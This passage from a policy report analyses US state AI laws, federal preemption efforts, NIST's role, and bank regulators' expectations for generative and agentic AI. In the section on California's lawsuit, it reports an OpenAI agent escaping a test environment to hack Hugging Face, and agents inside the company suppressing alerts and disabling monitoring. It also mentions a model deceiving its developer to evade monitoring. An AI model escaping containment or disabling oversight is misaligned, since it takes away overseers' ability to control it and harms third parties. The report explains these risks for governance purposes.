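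The committee that sets many of the rules for those systems must now help write the AI governance policy. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* that Trump re-established the committee in June and named the NSA's director as national manager for the systems. The committee's existing security rules already draw on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. If the NSA and its partners publish the baseline AI practices in enough detail for outsiders to test them, vendors could adopt them as they adopted the encryption list. If the NSA keeps an AI threshold classified, developers would be asked to take it on trust, as they once were with *P* and *Q*.

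## Do state AI laws set a national default?

State laws are setting a national default for what the largest AI developers publish about catastrophic risk. California made these developers publish safety frameworks, and New York copied most of California's law. A framework on a company's website is the same in every state. State and city rules on AI in hiring and similar decisions have had much less effect. Colorado repealed its main AI law before it took effect, and researchers found little evidence of New York City's hiring law on employers' websites.

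### Four state laws

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
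| New York RAISE Act | The same developers | Much the same, plus registration | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses that use automated systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and the systems' developers | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | Up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection act | 1 January 2027 |
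| Texas HB 149 | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas | No AI intended to discriminate unlawfully or encourage suicide or crime | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation; up to $40,000 a day if it continues | 1 January 2026 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits this to three causes: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from human control. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity probably matters more to it than the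 fine.

Colorado's law has changed the most. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It presumed that a developer had taken such care if it met the act's other requirements. Legislators failed to amend the act in 2025 and instead moved its start from February to June 2026 (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's pressure on state laws and the European Union's delay of its own AI Act among the reasons for the change. The replacement drops the compulsory impact assessments.

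Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer in Denver that uses software to rank job applicants must tell them so beforehand. If it rejects somebody partly because of the ranking, it has 30 days to explain the software's role. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a review by a person with the authority to change the decision, although the employer has to offer the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The developer must tell the employer about the software's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. The developer's duty is the most likely to affect other states, because a developer would probably give every customer the same document.

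Colorado's attorney general filed draft rules on 11 August and took comments until 26 October, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The final rules are due by 1 January, when the law takes effect. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay that date.

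The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* mostly prohibits intentional misuse of AI, so a system that happens to disadvantage one group does not break the law on that basis alone. A company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The act doesn't require private companies to test their systems or keep records. After a complaint, however, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring, which a company will have trouble providing if it has kept no such records.

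### What New York copied from California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The next month, California state senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill SB 53 to set transparency rules for large developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the RAISE Act, like Wiener's earlier bill SB 1047, already covered only large developers. California enacted its law first, in September, but New York's legislators had already agreed on whom to regulate.

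Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the act "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the original text and replaced it with California's, which the drafters changed only slightly, as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows.

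| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and revenue thresholds | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than $500 million | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from three causes | Same |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Report on each new model | On or before release | Same |
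| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
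| Power to add reporting duties | Not in the act | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in the act |

The ten framework topics include how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. New York also copied California's explanation of why the law was needed. Both legislatures found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that some were publishing too little. By their own account, the states made the companies' existing practice compulsory.

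New York kept the 72-hour deadline from its original bill. A developer that reports every incident to both states within 72 hours of first suspecting it will comply with both laws, so New York's deadline will probably become the working one in January. New York also chose a regulator experienced in writing detailed rules, the Department of Financial Services, which wrote the cybersecurity rule that the Federal Trade Commission later drew on. The department's new office can ask developers for more information without returning to the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law dropped a provision in the original bill that would have given the attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols.

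### Laws that point to NIST

In Texas, a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk. A company that finds the violation through testing or a customer's feedback can escape liability without following any framework.

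The slow revision of the AI RMF has done this defence little harm so far, because an old version remains the most recent until NIST publishes another. Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbour gives companies a year to move to a new version, but the Texas act has no such period. A company that followed the profile faithfully could therefore lose the defence as soon as NIST publishes an update. It would then have to argue that it still complied "substantially", or that the old version counted as another recognised framework.

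The 2024 NIST profile lists harmful bias among its risks. If NIST removed that passage under the White House's instructions, a company could keep its defence in Texas while doing less to look for bias. Changing the profile's title could also complicate the defence, because the Texas act gives the title in full, with "Artificial Intelligence" in it twice, and new federal documents now say "Super Intelligence". This matters less, since a court would probably look past the title.

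Under Colorado's 2024 act, a company could defend itself by finding and fixing a violation while following the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works. That would have given companies a strong reason to adopt NIST's framework, but the legislature repealed the provision before anyone could use it. The replacement law names no AI standard, and complying with it is no defence under other laws. Montana still uses NIST's framework in a narrow field, through a 2025 law that directs operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to consider the framework or a similar standard in their risk policies.

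California and New York don't offer a general safe harbour, though developers have to explain how they use national and international standards. Both states let their regulators accept a federal incident-reporting rule or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rule if it is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow federal guidance under this option would break state law if it then failed to do so, which means voluntary NIST guidance could become binding on developers that opted in.

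### Do companies follow these laws nationally?

The framework requirement is close to what Bradford calls non-divisible, because a developer sells the same model in California and Ohio, and its framework has to cover the model itself. The framework Anthropic published for SB 53 in December 2025 described how the company assesses the models it sells everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's law that month but also called for a federal one.

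These frameworks are weak evidence of California's influence, however, because most of the leading developers had published one before the law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. The law added a penalty for large developers that break their own frameworks. It also requires them to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of materially changing a framework.

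The first public dispute of this kind came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework had promised. OpenAI disagreed and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute illustrates a weakness in the law. Companies must keep their promises but can decide how much to promise, so developers now have a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

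Incident reports provide little evidence yet of whether state laws set a national default. California keeps them confidential and exempts them from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary on or after 1 January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. Even then, the evidence will be limited because a developer can easily send an incident report to one state and not another. It would be better evidence if companies began sending the same reports to customers or other governments.

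### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried something similar for hiring software, with much less effect. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates before using the tool. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations.

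The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 80 of 400 women and 150 of 500 men, the rates are 20 and 30 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.67. Federal employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city doesn't require any particular ratio, but an employer that publishes 0.67 has given useful evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination.

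For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). These are not compliance rates, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool assists a decision enough for the law to apply, and outsiders usually can't see how employers use their tools. A missing report can mean that the employer has no covered tool, has interpreted the law in its own favour or is ignoring the law.

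A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 suggests that part of the gap is real. The city's enforcement agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received two complaints in two years, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law.

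SB 53 avoids most of these problems. It covers few companies, identifies them by computing power and revenue, and requires documents that anyone can look for on a website. Colorado's new law is more like New York City's, because an employer can say that a score did not "materially influence" its decision. Colorado's attorney general may adopt presumptions about when a score has that influence, but without them the state could have the same problem as New York City.

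### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to his office's signing message, Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 because nobody yet knew what federal law would be. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

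The best-known lawsuit is xAI's challenge to Colorado's 2024 act, which the Justice Department joined in April 2026, three weeks before the act was repealed. The federal government therefore got much of what it wanted without a ruling on whether the act was lawful. It would have a harder case against SB 53 if it argued only that one state may not burden companies in others, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. Developers might do better to argue that compulsory safety reports violate their freedom of speech.

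Only Congress can settle the matter quickly, and several proposals are before it:

- **A House draft from June 2026.** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws for three years, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies laws on AI development. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
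- **A Senate draft from September 2026.** It would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The two drafts compete with dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development than before but saw no quick way to pass a law. Congress had passed neither draft by early December.

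Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A Pentagon contract could therefore excuse a developer from part of the law.

### One national rule or several?

One argument for a single national rule is cost. Trump warned in his order of "50 discordant" state standards, and a small company can't pay lawyers to help it comply with each one. Another argument is democratic. If a developer changes its only model to satisfy California, Texans get a product shaped by legislators they could not vote for. The federal government also has classified information about threats that a state emergency office lacks.

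The states' best reply is that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. State laws can also serve as experiments. Colorado's legislators reconsidered their first attempt before it applied to anyone, and New York adopted wording that California had already debated. A federal law that overrode the states without replacing their rules would leave large developers free to stop publishing their frameworks.

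Frontier developers have a weak case that state rules conflict. New York's law shares nearly all its definitions with California's, and one set of documents can largely satisfy both, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law another unique state standard. Employers have a stronger case, because a company that hires in several cities can face an annual audit in New York City, notice and explanation requirements in Denver, and a ban on intentional discrimination in Dallas. The June draft seems aimed at the wrong group, since it would suspend state laws on AI development, which are mostly consistent, and might leave the rules on hiring tools in place.

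The September draft is a more serious alternative because it would replace the state laws with a federal duty. Someone would then have to decide what a careful developer does, and the frameworks that developers publish for California and New York would be obvious evidence. Much of the state laws' content could therefore survive their being replaced.

### Can an attorney general's lawsuit set a standard of care?

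California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is asking a court to decide what care OpenAI should have taken. He sued the company on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which one of its AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants the court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue.

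SB 53 would have been a weaker tool. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and the attack may not have qualified as a critical safety incident under the act. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But SB 53 leaves other state laws in force, so Bonta could use older and broader ones.

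California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and that the suit singles it out for a problem at every major AI laboratory. That reply may help OpenAI more with the public than in court. If every laboratory tests dangerous agents in the same inadequate way, a judge can find the whole industry careless, as Learned Hand did with the tugboat owners.

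Even a ruling against OpenAI might not define reasonable care, because the court in a public nuisance case decides whether a company unreasonably interfered with the public's rights and need not describe what a careful laboratory does. Such cases are also slow and uncertain. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, a California appeals court largely upheld their liability in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in the state's case against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson.

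A settlement could come sooner and include more detail. The Federal Trade Commission has settled most of its privacy and data security cases, and the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that companies study those settlements much as they would court rulings. A settlement with OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, but its competitors' lawyers would read it closely.

The suit may also discourage openness. Bonta drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 requires some disclosure, but much of what OpenAI published went beyond the legal minimum. Its competitors may now hesitate to do the same, since a candid report could later appear in a complaint.

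If the court orders changes, the order will need precise terms. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a data security order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it demanded a "reasonable" security programme without saying what that meant. California would have to specify, for example, which network connections a test agent may use and who monitors it. NIST and its partner agencies published advice on those points in October. That was too late to show what OpenAI should have done in July, but a judge could copy the advice into an order.

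## What do bank regulators now expect of generative AI?

Federal bank regulators expect banks to control the risks of generative AI but have not set a standard for doing so. Their new guidance on models, issued in April 2026, excluded generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as producing text. Examiners still asked banks about both, and in November the OCC published a list of points for its examiners to consider. These questions also affect AI vendors, because banks are responsible for the products they buy.

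### The April guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter on which large banks had built their model risk departments. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. It keeps the main ideas that independent experts with enough standing should challenge a bank's models and that the bank should compare the results with what later happens. But it covers fewer models and fewer banks.

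| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and most fixed-rule software are excluded |
| Which banks | All sizes, though the FDIC generally started at $1 billion in assets | Mainly those above $30 billion |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
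| Model inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Under the new definition, a system that estimates the chance of fraud from past payments is still a model, but a filter that blocks every card payment from abroad above $5,000 is not, because it only follows a fixed rule. Fewer than 100 of the country's more than 4,000 banks have over $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking.

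The agencies also let a bank match its effort to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much of the business relies on it. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it matter more. If the business need is urgent, a bank can use a model before validating it, as long as the bank tells users about the model's limitations and considers extra controls.

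The change in wording about inventories is good evidence that SR 11-7 spread widely. In 2011 the regulators told banks to keep an inventory, and fifteen years later they described keeping one as normal.

The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Fear of such criticism was a main reason banks had followed SR 11-7.

### What the footnotes keep

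Under a footnote to that sentence, the agencies can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance. But if the bank has lent $2 billion using a model nobody tested, the examiner can call that unsafe and cite the lack of testing as part of the evidence.

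Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. The agencies called these systems "novel and rapidly evolving" but said that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Other laws still apply. For example, a lender that refuses an application has to give the true reasons, even if a chatbot drafted the letter.

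SR 26-2 still covers other kinds of AI, so the boundary is awkward when a lender combines covered and excluded models. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes the income figures to an ordinary credit-scoring model. SR 26-2 covers only the scoring model, but if the language model misreads a payslip, the score will be wrong. The agencies list input quality among the sources of model risk, so a careful validator would have to check the language model's output anyway.

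In its version of the guidance, the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request can be a first step towards guidance, but it doesn't commit the regulators to anything. Five federal agencies asked similar questions about AI in 2021, and no joint guidance on AI followed.

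### What examiners have been asking

Examiners did not wait for new guidance. By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking detailed questions about AI in routine examinations, according to Reuters reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They wanted to know:

- whether an AI system can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits;
- whether the bank can shut the system down;
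- whether vendors, and the vendors' subcontractors, meet the bank's own standards for governance and security;
- what the bank will do if the AI fails.

Reuters' sources said regulators asked the questions only to understand how banks use AI. Even so, a bank that can't say who would switch off an AI agent now knows it needs to decide. A good answer would require naming that person, making sure they can cancel the agent's access to other systems, and having staff or older software ready to take over the work.

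By October regulators' questions had shifted towards security. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. British and European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. That month the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

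Banks face a difficult decision about whether to use agents for defence. In May the OCC reported that AI was making attacks faster and easier but could also help banks defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). A bank that keeps agents out of its defences may respond too slowly to an automated attack, but using them means giving software wide access to its most sensitive systems.

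These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many banks were asked the questions or whether any bank faced consequences for its answers.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published its framework for examiners as Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*. It applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers other kinds. OCC staff prepared it with AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

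The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong interest rate, for example, the examiner should treat it as a compliance problem. The framework groups sixteen components under six "pillars", and some components appear under more than one pillar.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is allowed to do | Permitted use |
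| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human review, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
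| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

SR 11-7 is hard to apply to a general-purpose model mainly because such a model has no single purpose to test. The OCC's first pillar therefore focuses on defining each use. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is and isn't for, who can start it, which data it can access, which actions it can take and when a person must step in. The bank may update the record after a material change.

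The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Which one is possible often depends on transaction volume. If an agent handles 10,000 transactions a day and each takes a minute to approve, the bank needs about 21 people working eight-hour days, and they would probably start approving without looking.

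Some of the old model risk principles carry over, but the OCC accepts that banks may need to adapt them. A generative model can give different answers to the same question, and its vendor may update it continuously, so a single validation soon goes out of date. The OCC suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It also treats an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit, much as the NSA and its partners do in their advice on agents.

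The resilience component also covers agents that the bank does not own. A customer's personal AI assistant might log in and move money for them. The bank can't test that assistant, so it has to control what the assistant can do through the bank's website or app.

### A drafting assistant and a payments agent

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The OCC says a use may be classified by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given the AI, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

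The table applies some of the factors that Morrison Foerster lists to two invented systems at the same bank.

| Factor | Drafting assistant | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafts replies to customers | Pays suppliers' invoices |
| Consequence of an error | A misleading letter, if nobody notices | Money goes to the wrong account |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct the draft | The bank may never recover the money |
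| Autonomy | None; an employee sends each letter | Starts payments of up to $10,000 by itself |
| Permissions | Can read the customer's file | Can read invoices and instruct the payment system |
| Likely tier | Low | High |

For the assistant, the bank might decide that an inventory entry, rules on customer data and regular checks of sample letters are enough. The agent needs payment limits, independent testing, a protected log, constant monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown.

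Average accuracy is a poor measure of the payments agent's worst risk. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day and gets one in 10,000 wrong. That is about one mistake a week, which costs the bank at most $10,000. But if an attacker takes control of the agent and keeps to its normal pace, the bank could lose 250 payments in an hour, or up to $2.5 million. If the bank can stop the agent within five minutes, the most it loses is about $210,000. A faster shutdown protects the bank more than a further gain in accuracy.

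A system can change tiers without any change to its model. For example, if the bank lets the drafting assistant send letters without review, nobody will catch a false statement before a customer relies on it. The April guidance is a poor basis for assigning tiers, because its definition of a model would probably exclude the rules-based agent in the OCC's example. A bank that based its controls on that definition could scrutinize an agent with access to its payment system less than a forecast of next year's deposits.

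### How much weight does the framework have?

Formally, the OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to OCC statements reported in Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The wording is cautious throughout. A bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure, and its board "may" set an appetite for AI risk, though banks don't have to define one separately.

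Risk managers will probably use it anyway. Morrison Foerster told clients that it gives insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank preparing for an examination has little reason to ignore the examiner's list. The OCC's handbook on model risk influenced banks in the same way before the agency withdrew it.

However, examiners now have less power to act on what they find. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners to material financial risks and limit how far back they can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The regulators said they wanted less attention to process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The OCC also published its internal policy on matters requiring attention, the formal criticisms that had given SR 11-7 much of its force. Compliance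 Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the OCC may still take action against a large bank for a practice it would tolerate at a community bank.

Regulators had some reason to cut back, since SR 11-7 had produced more paperwork than they intended. But many AI controls look like matters of process until something goes wrong, as JPMorgan's hand-operated spreadsheets did before the London Whale's losses. An examiner who finds that nobody has recorded an AI agent's permissions now has to connect the missing record to a material financial risk, which is hard to do before the agent has caused a loss.

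### State supervisors and other regulators

State supervisors have gone further in telling banks what to expect. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook for examining AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that it contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. The playbook covers generative AI, which the federal guidance on models leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

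The 79 per cent figure overstates the states' influence on the industry because it counts small and large banks equally. The largest banks mostly have national charters and answer to the OCC. But the playbook does cover smaller banks below the $30 billion mark in the April guidance. State regulators are also bringing AI into routine supervision of companies that aren't banks, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). These include many mortgage lenders and money transfer firms that states license and federal bank examiners don't visit.

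Other financial regulators mostly explain how existing rules apply to AI:

- **The Treasury.** In February 2026 it released a voluntary AI risk framework for financial firms, which the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group, had developed. The framework adapts NIST's AI RMF into 230 control objectives, and a firm that makes little use of AI needs fewer of them.
- **New York.** In October 2024 the state's Department of Financial Services explained how its cybersecurity rule applies to AI, including fake voices and video that could fool a login check. A year later it suggested that firms consider contract terms on suppliers' use of AI and on whether suppliers may train models with the firms' data.
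- **Insurance regulators.** About half the states have issued the 2023 bulletin from the insurance regulators' association. It asks insurers for a written programme governing AI, and for contract terms that let them audit AI vendors and require vendors to cooperate with regulators' enquiries.

The Treasury's framework matters most to NIST's influence. Banks that adopt it will follow NIST's structure, but with more exact controls than NIST wrote, and without waiting for NIST to finish revising the AI RMF. Financial trade groups did something similar in 2018, when they organized a more detailed set of questions largely around the functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

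### Did regulators leave a gap?

Critics of the April guidance mainly complain that it gives the least detail on the systems banks worry about most. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, especially about agents. It cites a 978 per cent rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, and says standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The rise is less alarming than it looks, because generative AI had few users in 2021 and there was little to sue over. The insurance gaps are a better reason for concern, since a bank could have to pay for a loss it had assumed was covered.

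In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In October, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, Law360 reports in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

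Regulators say that definitive guidance would soon be out of date. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) acknowledges that they see detailed guidance as impractical at the current pace of change but argues that banks still have to address the risks. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have some tools for making sure that AI systems operate safely.

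The reply is a convincing argument against prescribing technical detail. If regulators had specified in 2023 how to test a chatbot, banks might now be running those tests on agents that move money. But it is a much weaker argument for giving no guidance at all. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years because it mostly described duties, such as independent review, that do not depend on a particular technology. The OCC wrote sixteen components for generative AI, and promised to update them regularly, less than seven months after the agencies set the technology aside as too new.

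The OCC's framework fills much of the gap for the banks the OCC supervises, but it is only advice to examiners. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not join it, so a banking group with subsidiaries under different regulators could face different questions about the same AI system.

### How the questions reach AI vendors

Most banks buy generative AI from vendors, so they can answer an examiner's questions only if those vendors give them the information. The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties covers the whole relationship, from choosing a vendor and negotiating the contract to monitoring the vendor's work and ending the contract. A bank remains responsible for any activity it outsources. The 2023 guidance applies to any supplier, so it covers generative AI products even though the April guidance on models excludes them.

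Suppose a bank buys a customer service agent from a small software firm. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model in a cloud company's data centre. When an examiner asks whether subcontractors meet the bank's standards, the bank sends questions to the software firm:

- Which model and version does the agent use, and who can change them?
- Does anyone train models on the bank's data?
- How soon will the firm report an incident or a change of model?
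- What can the agent still do if the bank cancels its access?
- Which other companies handle the data?

The software firm can't answer all of these questions alone, so it asks the developer and the cloud company. No legal duty like the flow-down clause in Pentagon contracts is needed, because the software firm loses the sale if it has no answers. Once it has them, it can give the same document to its next customer, even if that customer isn't a bank.

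Large banks can get more concessions from vendors than small ones can. A bank with a trillion dollars in assets can negotiate for notice before each model update, or for a version that stays fixed until it finishes testing. A community bank usually has to accept the developer's standard terms or turn down the product. If it accepts, it can limit the data and permissions it gives the agent, or rely on an outside audit that the vendor provides to all its customers.

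Under SR 26-2, a bank using a vendor's model should try to understand its design, development data and performance, though the agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code and data. Developers of large language models usually reveal little about their training data, even to their largest customers. The bank can still test the product on its own tasks, so it is more likely to ask the vendor for test results and notice of changes than for a full account of how the model was built.

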